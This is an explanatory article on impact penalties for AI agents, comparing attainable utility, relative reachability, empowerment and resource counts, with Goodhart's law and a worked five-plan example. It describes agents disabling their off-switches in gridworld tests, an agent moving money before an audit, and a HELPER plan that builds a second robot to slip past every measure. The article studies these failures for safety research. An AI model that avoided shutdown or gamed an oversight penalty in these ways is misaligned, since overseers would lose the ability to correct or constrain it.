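# Combining several power measures in one impact penalty

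## Background: impact penalties, power and Goodhart's law

An impact penalty reduces an AI agent's task reward in proportion to how much its actions change the world, or change what the agent and others can do in it. Designers hope this would let people give an agent a crude or even mistaken goal without risking a disaster. Researchers have proposed several formulas for measuring this change, but each misses something. One response is to penalize the agent on several measures at once, so that when one formula fails to penalize a plan, another does. How well that works depends on what the formulas have in common and how hard the agent searches for a way around them.

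### The part of the reward that nobody writes down

A household robot might have the job of fetching groceries. At any moment the house is in some *state*, such as the robot being in the hall with the front door shut and a vase on the table beside it. The robot can take *actions*, such as stepping forward, opening the door, picking up a bag or doing nothing. Each action leads to a new state, which can depend partly on chance, such as whether a gust comes in through the open door. The *reward* is a number that the designer attaches to each state, perhaps 1 when the groceries are on the kitchen counter and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. The robot looks for the policy that collects the most reward over time, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The *optimal value* of a state is the highest total discounted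 reward the robot could expect to collect from that state onward. The states, actions, transitions between states, rewards and discount factor together make up a *Markov decision process*.

The vase does not appear in this reward, so a robot that smashes it on the way out loses no reward. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits a reward into a part about the task and a part about how the agent should treat its surroundings. The task part is fairly easy to write, because the designer has been thinking about the task. The other part has to cover everything that ought to stay as it is, and a designer who remembers to include the vase will still leave out something else, such as the cat.

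The list also grows with the agent's abilities. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, pointed out that a powerful enough system could filter the spam from an email account by shutting down the internet, or rid a patient of cancer by killing her and destroying all the cells in her body. A clause against killing people then needs company: clauses against imprisoning them, against making them miserable, and so on. Instead of extending the list, they proposed to penalise impact in general:

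U = u − λR

Here u is the agent's score on its task, R is the penalty function, and λ (they write μ) is the *penalty strength*, the number that multiplies the penalty. They wanted u to have an upper limit that the agent can easily approach, and R to have no upper limit, because otherwise an agent could offset an enormous impact with an enormous success at its task. Lindner and colleagues found that one version of this form, in which R is a distance between the actual state and a reference state, covers most later proposals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still uses a λ-weighted penalty of this kind.

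Choosing λ is difficult, and tuning it can't correct for an impact measure R that ranks plans badly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot can leave by the door, for 10 points of task reward and an impact of 1, or through the window, which is quicker, for 12 points and an impact of 5. Standing still scores zero on both. For any λ between 0.5 and 10, the robot uses the door. Now suppose a cruder measure gives the door an impact of 4.5 and the window still 5. The robot then stands still if λ is above 2.4 and goes through the window if λ is below 2.4, and no value of λ makes it use the door. Armstrong and Levinstein feared something like this. They thought a designer who starts with a very large λ and lowers it in small steps might go straight from an idle agent to a dangerous one.

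Impact must also be measured against a *baseline*. Armstrong and Levinstein used the world in which the AI never turned on, and kept that world possible by sending the start signal through a wire with a tiny chance of failure. Later work mostly uses what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, which is commonly defined in two ways. For the robot's tenth step, the *inaction baseline* is the house as it would be if the robot had stood still for all ten steps. The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the house as it would be if the robot had taken the first nine steps and stood still only for the tenth. Both have faults. For example, doing nothing is a poor standard of safety for an agent that is driving a car. Every measure that uses a baseline inherits its faults.

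### Why penalise power

We still have to define what R measures. It cannot simply count physical changes, because every action moves atoms and the differences spread. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, retell the case of an AI which works out that its actions have put the Earth very slightly off balance, and that this will shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, that shift is far larger than the effect of killing every human being. The definition therefore has to draw on some notion of what matters to people. Victoria Krakovna, who introduced one of the best-known impact measures, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a measure probably cannot be both useful and free of human values.

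Measuring power brings in less of human values than a full list of harms would, because the same few things serve a great many goals. Someone with money can do more of almost anything, and someone locked in a room can do less. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this into mathematics. They defined the power of a state as the average, over many possible reward functions r, of how well an agent could do from there:

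POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V*ᵣ(s, γ) − r(s)]

V*ᵣ is the optimal value under r, E is the average over the reward functions, and the subtraction removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't control. The factor in front keeps the total bounded as γ approaches 1. If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has power 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move to another state and stay there has power 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With nine places to stay, all one step away, the power is 9/10.

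An agent that is switched off has no further options. Turner and colleagues proved that most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open in environments with certain symmetries, including many where the agent can be shut down. The theorem concerns optimal policies in formal models, and they make no claim about when real systems might behave this way. Philosophers have since debated how widely the theorem applies. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) concludes that it does not ground the claim that artificial agents will pursue their goals to catastrophic lengths. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea that they will seek power, but argues that it may have little predictive use because real alternatives often cannot be ranked by power. The paper makes an exception for near-absolute power, which would tempt most agents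 unless their other prospects were already very good or the downsides of seeking it were very large.

An impact penalty doesn't need the stronger claim, only the weaker one that an agent with a wrong goal does more damage when it has more power, which is hard to deny. The agent doesn't have to be malicious. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a comparison with people who cut down a rainforest in pursuit of something else, with no wish to hurt the animals. An agent's power also determines whether anyone can correct a mistake. In a comment under Barnett's *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (2019), Turner described two ways for things to go permanently wrong. The agent changes the world so that what people want is no longer feasible, or it gains or keeps so much power that they cannot correct it.

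Power can't be measured directly, so every *power measure* is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Four such measures recur below. Attainable utility is the best score an agent could get on a given goal from its current state. Relative reachability measures how much harder states have become to reach than they would have been under the baseline. Empowerment is the amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can transmit to its later observations. A resource count tallies listed assets such as money, computing power or access rights.

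### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, remarked that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The popular wording, which opens *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Most discussions of the law concern a score that someone tries to raise. Under an impact penalty, the agent instead gains by finding plans with low measured power, and in some of those plans the actual power will be high.

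Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separated four mechanisms. Each of them can spoil a power measure.

- Regressional Goodhart is selection for noise. A robot that compares ten thousand plans by a slightly random estimate of attainable utility will pick one that owes part of its low reading to luck.
- Extremal Goodhart happens when selection leads into unusual territory where the old relationship fails. Money tracks influence well enough among ordinary firms, but a search for plans with very few assets may turn up a penniless agent whose advice a whole ministry follows.
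- Causal Goodhart comes from the designers' own intervention. They notice that influential agents hold many passwords and take the passwords away; if the passwords were only a sign of how far the staff trusted the agent, the count drops and the influence stays.
- Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with aims of its own. An agent that knows its designers count the accounts in its name moves the money to a friendly company before the audit.

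These differ in how much they should worry a designer. Regressional error is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest kind to overcome, since someone who knows how noisy a proxy is can correct for the noise. Extremal failures are harder to predict because there is no sign of them in the ordinary range. *On Goodhart's law* models a measure as the true goal plus an error, and the harm depends on how the error is distributed. If the errors are normally distributed, the harm is slight. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's (so that huge errors are more common than huge successes), then the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores, and optimizing the measure further makes things worse.

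The adversarial case is closest to an impact penalty. Manheim and Garrabrant model a regulator who offers an agent an incentive, so that the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the regulator's metric. Subtracting a weighted metric instead of adding it gives u − λR. The penalty therefore gives the agent a reason to lower the measured value of R by whatever means are easiest, even if it doesn't resent its designers.

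Such gaps can arise even when the measure is of humanity's power and the agent is trying to increase it. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes a hypothetical row of boxes full of switches, each controlling one aspect of the world. The human cannot open the boxes and can operate only some of the switches. A robot that maximises the human's measured power opens a box, hands over the switches the human can operate and moves on to the next box, because handing over the rest would take time and add nothing to the score. Most of the switches in every box are left with the robot, so it ends up with more power than the human without having sought it. A measure of the robot's own power would have shown this straight away, which is a reason to use more than one measure.

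### Several measures at once

The proposal, then, is a *combined penalty*: compute several power measures for each plan and build R from all of them. The idea of making an agent satisfy many tests at the same time goes back to Armstrong and Levinstein, who called their version "twenty billion questions". They would describe the world by a huge number of coarse and unrelated facts. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Call the list of values in a possible world w its vector V_w, and let X be the event that the AI comes on. The penalty is then the largest shift in probability that the AI's presence brings about:

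R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | not X)|

The AI estimates the probabilities itself, so nobody has to measure the air in Dhaka. The facts serve only to sort possible worlds into cells. No single fact is a good measure of impact, but the method relies on the assumption that an agent cannot gain great power without changing some of the facts. Armstrong and Levinstein thought it would take millions of facts, if not billions, to constrain a superintelligent system.

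Two footnotes in their paper give the optimistic and pessimistic expectations that people still have of combined penalties. The optimistic one is that the AI must satisfy all the constraints at once, so each added variable makes a high-impact plan harder to find, and this difficulty "should grow fairly rapidly". For power measures, the hope is that each formula penalizes plans that the others miss. The pessimistic one is that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and then set every variable to any value it liked. They therefore saw the list as a way to catch an agent before it starts on sweeping changes, and expected much less of it afterwards. The same worry applies to a handful of power measures, because an agent that searches hard enough may find the plans that all of them miss.

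Armstrong and Levinstein offered neither a proof nor an experiment for either expectation. Manheim and Garrabrant, who work with a single metric throughout, say in a footnote that using several follows "similar dynamics", without elaborating. No one seems to have published a test of a penalty that combines attainable utility, relative reachability, empowerment and a resource count. The evidence therefore has to come from related work, such as penalties built from many goals and ensembles of reward models (sets of learned estimates of what people prefer, which designers combine in the hope that their errors differ).

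There is also reason to doubt that the optimism about billions of facts carries over to four formulas. Armstrong and Levinstein chose their facts to be as broad and diverse as possible, including unrelated ones such as air pressure in Dhaka and share prices in Shanghai. Power measures are all meant to capture the same thing, several of them from the same agent's standpoint, so they may well fail together.

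## Four measures of power and what each one misses

Whether the four measures fail together depends on what each one computes. Attainable utility, relative reachability and empowerment have published formulas, but a designer who uses a resource count has to write their own. A penalty can include each of the four as a difference from the baseline.

### Attainable utility

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) measures what an agent could still achieve, rather than what it already has. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the blog post that proposed AUP, illustrates the difference by comparing a person's savings with the money she could make over the next year by doing her best. AUP penalises two ways of changing what an agent could achieve. The agent can spend energy or materials on its own goal, which leaves less for other goals, or it can improve itself or gather resources, which makes it better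 at nearly every goal.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, turned this into a formula for ordinary reinforcement learning. Besides the task reward R, the designer supplies a list of *auxiliary rewards* R₁ to R_N, which are other goals the agent might have had. For each of them, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could expect under Rᵢ if it took action a in state s and did its best for Rᵢ from then on. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty for an action is

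PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent maximises

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s), with SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The division turns the penalty into a fraction of what the agent could attain after doing nothing for a step, so multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten doesn't change the penalty. The agent estimates how well it could do on each auxiliary goal but never pursues any of them.

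The agent learns these estimates by Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method. After every step, it moves its estimate for each auxiliary reward slightly towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. It updates all the estimates from the same experience and needs no model of its world. Turner and colleagues' agents learned over 6,000 short episodes, acting at random for the first 4,000.

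Their tests used five small grid worlds. In four of them, a robot can cause harm by jamming a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch or stopping a pallet on its way to someone. In the fifth, it earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and the harm would be putting the vase back afterwards. The auxiliary rewards contained no information about these harms, since each one gave every state a random number between 0 and 1. The robot normally had thirty of these rewards, but Turner and colleagues found that five were enough. They take this as a sign that the best attainable scores for different goals rise and fall together. A crate stuck in a corner makes many goals harder, so a few arbitrary goals are likely to include one that it affects.

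An AUP agent that planned ahead with a perfect model behaved well in all five worlds. The agent that learned without a model failed in the off-switch world because of how the formula calculates the penalty. Suppose the only auxiliary reward pays 1 for every step the robot is on, and that people will switch it off unless it disables the switch within two steps. If it disables the switch now, it can attain 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 when γ is 0.996. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch on the next step, so it can attain 249. The penalty before scaling is therefore only 1, although the robot has avoided a shutdown that would have removed nearly all of this reward. The planning agent avoids this problem by simulating both choices, each followed by inaction until the ninth step, and comparing the results there. By then the robot is running in one case and off in the other. The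 penalty still misses anything that happens after the ninth step.

The off-switch is also the reason the formula takes absolute values, which penalise gains in attainable utility as well as losses. A robot that avoids shutdown ends up with more attainable utility than it would have had, and a penalty on losses alone would not penalise it for this. But this also means AUP discourages improvements that people would welcome.

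Scaling can also keep the robot from finishing its task. In these worlds the episode ended when the robot reached its goal, and after that it could collect no auxiliary reward. The penalty for finishing was therefore equal to SCALE, and the net reward for finishing was 1 − λ, so the robot never finished when λ was above 1.

The main gap in AUP is that it measures only the auxiliary rewards on its list. If none of them depends on the cat, AUP doesn't penalize the robot for harming it. Even a reward that depends on the right thing can miss a loss, because Qᵢ records only the best available score. If a reward is given for having a vase and there are two vases, breaking one doesn't change Qᵢ. The original blog post addressed the gap in principle by using every computable utility function as its list. It proved that an agent can't change how well it could do on its own goal without changing how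 well it could do on at least one other. A real list might have thirty entries, and the proof doesn't guarantee that the affected goal is one of them.

An impact penalty must also specify whose utility the agent should preserve. *Towards a New Impact Measure* considers measuring the utility humanity could attain, but uses the agent's own attainable utility as a proxy, partly because the human version is complicated and partly because the proxy seemed to lead to better behaviour. A plan that doesn't change the agent's own attainable utility therefore incurs no penalty, however much it changes what everyone else can attain.

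*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adds the practical objections that AUP requires the agent to learn an optimal Q-function for every auxiliary reward, gives no principled way to set λ, and offers no guarantee about how often the agent will do something it shouldn't. The paper replaces the Q-functions with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the agent runs, which guarantees a bound on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The designer still has to choose what to score.

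### Relative reachability

A simpler measure is whether the agent can still return to the baseline state. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows why this is not enough. A robot that has broken one vase can never return to the state in which the vase was whole, so it has already incurred the maximum penalty and can break ninety-nine more without increasing it. In one of the paper's test worlds, a box stands between the robot and its goal. The robot can push the box aside, where it remains movable, or take a shorter path and push it into a corner, where it stays forever. Neither push lets the robot return to the exact starting state, because even if it pushes the movable box back, it ends up on the other side of the box. Both pushes therefore get the same penalty, so the robot takes the shorter path and jams the box.

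*Relative reachability* (RR) fixes this by considering every state. First define how reachable a state y is from a state x:

R(x; y) = max over policies π of E[γᵣ^N]

Here N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γᵣ = 0.99, a kitchen two steps away has a reachability of 0.99², or 0.980. If the robot blocks the hall with a cupboard and now needs ten steps, reachability falls to 0.904. If the robot permanently seals off the kitchen, reachability falls to 0. With γᵣ = 1, the formula gives the probability of ever reaching the kitchen, which the detour doesn't change but sealing off the kitchen reduces to 0.

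The measure compares the current state s with the baseline state s′ and averages the losses over the whole set of states 𝒮:

RR(s; s′) = (1/|𝒮|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

In the box world, pushing the box into the corner gets a larger penalty than pushing it to the side, because it rules out every state in which the box is anywhere else. The robot with this penalty took the longer path. To account for delayed effects, Krakovna and colleagues also imagine the agent doing nothing from now on, in both the actual and the baseline case, and add up the discounted differences over all later steps. This is more thorough than comparing the two cases at one later step.

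Computing RR means keeping a table with an entry for every pair of states. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, the agent started with every state marked as unreachable from every other. Each time it observed a move from one state to another, it updated the entries linking states that led to the first with states reachable from the second. This works for a small grid, but a house with forty objects, each either in its place or not, has about a trillion states even if the robot's position is ignored, and so about a trillion trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues say that the exact measure is not tractable beyond gridworlds and suggest using a set of representative states instead. This has the same weakness as a short list of auxiliary rewards, because the measure would miss damage that affects only states outside the set.

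RR is good at registering permanent losses, even when the robot compensates for them. If the robot destroys one thing and makes another, it can no longer reach the states with the first thing intact, and the new states don't offset that loss. But because RR counts only losses, it doesn't penalize gains. A robot that picks up the keys to every office in the building has lost no states, so its RR penalty is zero. Krakovna and colleagues tested this on the off-switch world with an inaction baseline, using versions of both RR and attainable utility. Agents penalized only for decreases disabled the switch, while agents penalized for changes in both directions left it alone. So this gap comes from the max in the formula, and a designer can close it by using absolute values, but the penalty then blocks improvements, as it does with AUP. Turner and colleagues expected that RR with absolute values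 and a stepwise baseline would pass all five of their tests.

Other gaps are harder to close. The average gives each state equal weight, so losing the states in which a teacup is whole can add as much to the penalty as losing those in which the cat is alive. The average also counts repeated damage much less each time. If a robot can break ten vases but never mend them, and we ignore time and the robot's position, there are 1,024 combinations of whole and broken vases, all reachable at the start. Breaking the first vase rules out half of them, so RR is 0.5. The second vase adds 0.25, and the tenth adds less than 0.001. RR is therefore about 0.999 for ten broken vases and 0.5 for one, and it gives a robot that has already broken nine very little reason to spare the last.

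Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning a weight for each state from human feedback, which would help with the cat but would reintroduce some of the human judgement that the measure was meant to avoid. They also note that a state still counts as reachable even if getting there would incur a very large negative reward, because the formula accounts only for the time the agent needs.

### Empowerment

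Empowerment comes from biology and robotics, where researchers wanted agents to have more of it. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed it as a general aim for an animal or robot with no particular task, which should keep its options open. Safety researchers later considered penalising empowerment because, as Turner and colleagues describe the reasoning, an agent with more control over its surroundings tends to have larger side effects.

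The definition treats the world as a communication channel, like a telephone line. The agent puts a message in by choosing a sequence of n actions, Aⁿ, and the message comes out as the reading S of its sensor n steps later. Empowerment in state s is the capacity of this channel:

Emp(s) = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; S | s)

I is the *mutual information* between the actions and the reading, measured in bits. It equals the uncertainty about the reading before anyone knows the agent's actions, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the actions make no difference to the reading, the two uncertainties are equal and the agent has zero bits of empowerment. The maximum is taken over every probability distribution p(aⁿ) the agent might use to choose its actions, so empowerment measures what the agent could do rather than what it will do.

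That maximum matters in an example from *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012), where an agent has 100 actions and 99 of them have the same effect. If the agent chose evenly among all 100, it would nearly always produce the common result, and the mutual information would be less than a tenth of a bit. But the agent effectively has two options, so it can transmit a full bit, the maximum, by choosing the odd action half the time.

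Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in their survey, *Empowerment*, that when nothing in the world is random, the empowerment formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about. On an open grid, a robot that can stay put or move in four directions can reach 5 squares in one step, which is 2.32 bits, and 61 squares in five steps, which is 5.93 bits.

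When outcomes are random, the usual method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It first gives every action sequence the same probability. For each sequence, it computes how much the distribution of results differs from the average over all sequences. It raises the probability of sequences with distinctive results, lowers the others, and repeats until the answer converges. This becomes difficult for longer sequences because there are so many of them. Five actions give 3,125 sequences of length five and almost ten million of length ten. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) describes the capacity as notoriously demanding to compute, and researchers often use an approximation instead.

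Most calculations are *open-loop*, meaning that the agent fixes all its actions in advance, which can make it look weaker than it is. For example, suppose a lamp comes on or stays off at random, and a robot may then press a switch that reverses it. If the robot has to decide beforehand, the lamp ends up random whatever it does, so the robot has zero bits of control. If it can look first, it can choose whether the lamp ends up on or off, which is one bit. Salge and colleagues expected the difference to be small in most settings. *Closed-loop* definitions allow the agent to react. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses one to measure the power of a person who watches the situation as they act. A capable AI system also watches as it acts, so a penalty should use the closed-loop version if it is practical to compute.

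A more basic limitation of empowerment is that it counts only effects that show up in the sensor. Klyubin and colleagues put a pushable box on their grid. When the sensor measured the positions of both the robot and the box, five-step empowerment rose from 5.93 bits far from the box to as much as 7.79 bits close to it, because the robot could reach the same square with the box in different places. When the sensor measured only the robot's position, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as with no box.

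Empowerment deliberately leaves out effects that the agent can't perceive. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv give an example in *Empowerment* (2005): a neurosurgeon might notice that you can make a particular neuron in your brain fire, but if you never perceive the result, it doesn't count towards your empowerment. That is reasonable if the aim is to motivate an animal, but it is close to the opposite of what the designer of an impact penalty wants, because much of what people mean by side effects is effects the agent doesn't notice. The designer can choose a wider sensor. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) writes the sensor as a matrix that selects which parts of the state count, and the matrix can select the full state. But then someone has to model the full state, and a designer who selects only some parts is again writing a list of what matters.

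Even with a perfect sensor, empowerment does not take into account what the agent's options are. Krakovna and colleagues considered penalising any reduction in empowerment relative to the baseline but decided that this would miss some side effects. In their example, a robot replaces a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase. It can no longer reach states that need the sushi but can now reach others that need the vase, and the number of reachable states could stay the same. Empowerment would then stay the same too, and the robot would receive no penalty for whatever it destroyed in the exchange.

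Empowerment also doesn't reflect how large an effect is. A robot that can either light a match or leave it alone has one bit of control, whether the fire would burn a wastepaper basket or the whole street. The many unpredictable ways the fire might spread add no bits, because the robot can't choose between them.

The logarithm handles the ten vases better than RR does, because each breakage halves the robot's options and so adds one bit to the penalty, whether it is the first or the tenth. But going from one million options to two million also adds one bit, the same as going from one option to two, so a robot that is already powerful can gain many more options for a small penalty.

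Turner and colleagues reject empowerment in one sentence, as "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding", without giving an example. This sensitivity can come from the length of a step, but not from extra actions with identical effects, because the maximum ignores those. On the open grid, a robot can reach 25 squares in three steps, or 4.64 bits. If the designer defines one action as two moves, the robot can reach 85 squares in three steps, or 6.41 bits, though it is no more capable than before. Comparing readings that use the same definition of a step removes some of this sensitivity, but the choice of n still determines which consequences come soon enough to count.

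### Resource counts

To judge how powerful someone is, most people would first ask what they own. Klyubin and colleagues mention money in the bank, a chimpanzee's social status and the sugar around a bacterium as measures of this kind, and reject them as too specific to apply to every creature. This is less of a drawback for a designer with only one agent to worry about. The designer can easily check a bank balance or a list of passwords, without estimating an optimal policy or enumerating the states of the world.

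There is no standard formula, but the simplest would be a weighted sum:

C(s) = Σⱼ wⱼ · nⱼ(s)

Here nⱼ is the amount of asset j that the agent holds in state s, and wⱼ is the weight that the designer gives that asset. The penalty could be the amount by which C exceeds its baseline value, or the size of its change from the baseline in either direction.

The theory behind such a count comes from *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), although they propose neither a count nor a penalty. They wanted to prove that agents with very different goals will gather resources. In their model, the world consists of separate regions. At each step the agent allocates its resources among the regions, and what it allocates to a region determines which actions it can take there. Each action uses up resources, preserves them or produces new ones. They call an action *null*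 if it produces no new resources.

Their main theorem concerns a region that the agent doesn't care about. Suppose that gathering resources there would return at least as many as it uses, and that with those resources the agent could do better elsewhere than it could with no outside resources. Then every optimal strategy includes at least one non-null action in that region, meaning that the agent will take something from it. The result depends very little on what the agent wants, so a rising count is a useful warning even when the agent's goal is unknown.

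A toy world illustrates this. Every region is a row of bits, each 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and turns the bit into a permanent X. It can also spend a unit to flip a 0 or a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If it is indifferent to one region, from almost any starting point it burns every bit there, or all but one.

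This small world also shows how a count can go wrong. Suppose the agent burns a bit in the neglected region, gains one unit of energy, and immediately spends it on a bit somewhere else. It can repeat this until the neglected region is all Xs, and a designer who compares its energy at the start and end will find no change. A count of everything the agent ever acquired would catch this. But flipping a bit is a null action, so an agent that starts with plenty of energy can rewrite an entire region without acquiring anything. A penalty on gains would then stay at zero, as it would if the agent broke a vase.

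Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a resource as anything that makes more actions available. Their examples include energy, matter, technology and whatever an agent needs for space travel. By that definition, a complete list would also have to include a reputation for honesty, a mayor's secret and the knowledge of which guard falls asleep on duty, so no one could write it all down. The list of harms in the household robot's reward had the same problem, except that the designer now has to foresee means instead of ends.

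The weights cause problems even for the assets on the list. Five keys to the same cupboard count for five times as much as one, although they open nothing more, and a master key counts the same as the key to the shed. A count also depends on who formally owns things. Computing power, which a designer would probably want near the top of the list, doesn't fit the formal model well. Benson-Tilsen and Soares place their agent outside its world, so the hardware it runs on isn't part of any region. They suggest one could represent extra computing power by letting the agent act more often once it has certain resources, but admit this is ad hoc.

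### Five plans and their readings

A small example makes the gaps easier to compare. Suppose a world has 16 states and no randomness. If a robot waits, it will be able to reach states 1 to 8. The states might be arrangements of the house, with an intact vase only in states 5 to 8 and with states 9 to 16 behind locked doors. The robot starts with no keys, has a sensor that shows exactly which state it is in, and has enough time that distance doesn't matter.

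The designer has chosen three auxiliary rewards. They pay 1 if state 7, state 2 or state 12 respectively is reachable, and 0 otherwise. A robot that waits therefore has attainable utilities of 1, 1 and 0. It is considering five plans:

- CAREFUL does the job and changes nothing else.
- BREAK loses states 5 to 8.
- SWAP loses states 5 to 8 and gains states 13 to 16.
- GRAB gains states 9 to 16, along with five access keys.
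- HELPER builds a second robot that gains everything GRAB would have gained, while the first robot's own options and keys stay as they were.

The attainable utility column below gives the average of the three absolute changes. Krakovna and colleagues also use the average, while Turner and colleagues use the sum. The empowerment column gives the absolute change from the baseline.

| Plan | Mean change in attainable utility | Share of the eight states lost | Change in empowerment (bits) | Keys held by the robot |
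|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAREFUL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BREAK | 1/3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| SWAP | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GRAB | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| HELPER | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting leaves the robot with eight reachable states, or 3 bits of empowerment. BREAK halves that to four states, or 2 bits, and GRAB doubles it to sixteen, or 4 bits, so each action changes empowerment by one bit. If the designer penalised only reductions in empowerment, the penalty for GRAB would be zero.

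SWAP has the same structure as the sushi and vase example. The robot can reach eight states before and eight after, so its empowerment doesn't change, but relative reachability counts the four original states it can no longer reach. It is hard to say whether the robot has become more powerful, a problem that *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* raises for ranking options by power. But half of what people could have had the robot do before is now impossible, and a penalty should count that loss.

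The relative reachability column gives the share of the eight initially reachable states that the robot has lost. Krakovna and colleagues' formula instead divides by all the states in the world, which would give 4/16, or 0.25. The choice of denominator affects how large λ has to be. If the designer's model included another 984 states that the robot could never have reached, Krakovna and colleagues' formula would give 0.004 for the same damage.

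Attainable utility appears to do best only because of where the designer placed the rewards. It is above zero for three of the four plans that change something, because BREAK and SWAP lose state 7 and GRAB gains state 12. If the rewards had been for states 1, 2 and 3, it would be zero for every plan. Of the 560 ways to choose three states out of sixteen, 288 (about 51%) let attainable utility register all three plans. It misses BREAK in 39% of the 560.

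Random rewards like those Turner and colleagues used do better, because they put a number on every state. Suppose the robot's attainable utility under such a reward is the highest number among the states it can reach. BREAK lowers this utility whenever the best of the eight states is one of the four the robot loses, which has a probability of one half. The probability that none of five independent rewards detects BREAK is therefore 1 in 32, and the same goes for GRAB. This may partly explain why five were enough in their experiments, although a small world in which half the states are at stake is an easy case. Five random rewards would usually miss harm that affects one state in a thousand.

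No choice of auxiliary rewards would help with HELPER, and neither would a longer list of assets that covered only what the first robot holds. The second robot has eight new states and five keys, but every number in the table is for the first robot.

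## How much the four measures overlap

Three of the four columns in the table of five plans are based on which states the robot can reach if it waits and which it can reach after acting. The fourth column is the number of keys, which matter because they make more states reachable. The example exaggerates the overlap because it is so simple. But attainable utility and relative reachability share a formula in any world, and empowerment depends on the same information when nothing is random.

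### One formula for attainable utility and reachability

Krakovna and colleagues treat both measures as cases of a *value-difference measure*. With the subtraction written as current minus baseline, it is

D(s; s′) = Σₖ wₖ · f(Vₖ(s) − Vₖ(s′))

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, and k runs over a list of goals. Vₖ(s) is the best score the agent could get on goal k from s, wₖ is the weight of that goal, and f turns a change in the score into a penalty. The designer chooses the goals, the weights and f.

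We can get relative reachability (RR) from the sum by using one goal for every state y in the world. Reaching y scores 1, and each step of delay multiplies the score by γᵣ, so the best expected score from s is the reachability R(s; y). If every goal has weight 1/|𝒮| and f counts only losses, so that f(x) = max(−x, 0), the sum is the RR formula.

Attainable utility uses the chosen auxiliary rewards instead, each with weight 1/N, and sets f(x) = |x| so that changes in both directions count. Naiff and Goel show that the version that divides by SCALE also fits, because the division only changes the weights.

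RR is therefore close to an attainable utility penalty with a very long list of very narrow goals, except that it ignores gains. Krakovna and colleagues add the condition that the agent can't reach the same state again later in the episode. Without this condition, a robot rewarded for being in the kitchen would get the reward on every visit, and attainable utility would measure how much time the robot could spend there rather than whether it could get there.

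An attainable utility penalty is thus already a combined penalty, because with thirty auxiliary rewards it adds up thirty separate measures of what the agent can do. Adding an RR penalty gives another sum over a longer list of goals. If a goal is on both lists, the new penalty counts its losses twice and its gains once, which has the same effect as changing f.

Krakovna and colleagues' experiments suggest that the two measures also behave alike. They used four small worlds, in which a robot could jam a box in a corner, take a dish of sushi away from a waiting customer, put a rescued vase back on the belt that would break it, or disable its off-switch. They tried three baselines in three of the worlds and two in the fourth, and let f count either losses alone or all changes. This gives 22 pairs of agents, one using discounted RR and the other discounted attainable utility, with the same world,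 baseline and f. In 21 pairs, both agents behaved safely or both behaved unsafely. In the remaining pair, the RR agent put the vase back while the attainable utility agent sometimes didn't. Krakovna and colleagues think this was probably because the learning failed to converge.

Changing f made more difference than changing the measure. In the off-switch world with an inaction baseline, for example, f determined the outcome for both measures. The worlds are tiny, though, and Krakovna and colleagues tuned the penalty strength separately for each penalty. The results show that the measures can produce the same behaviour, but not that their readings agree.

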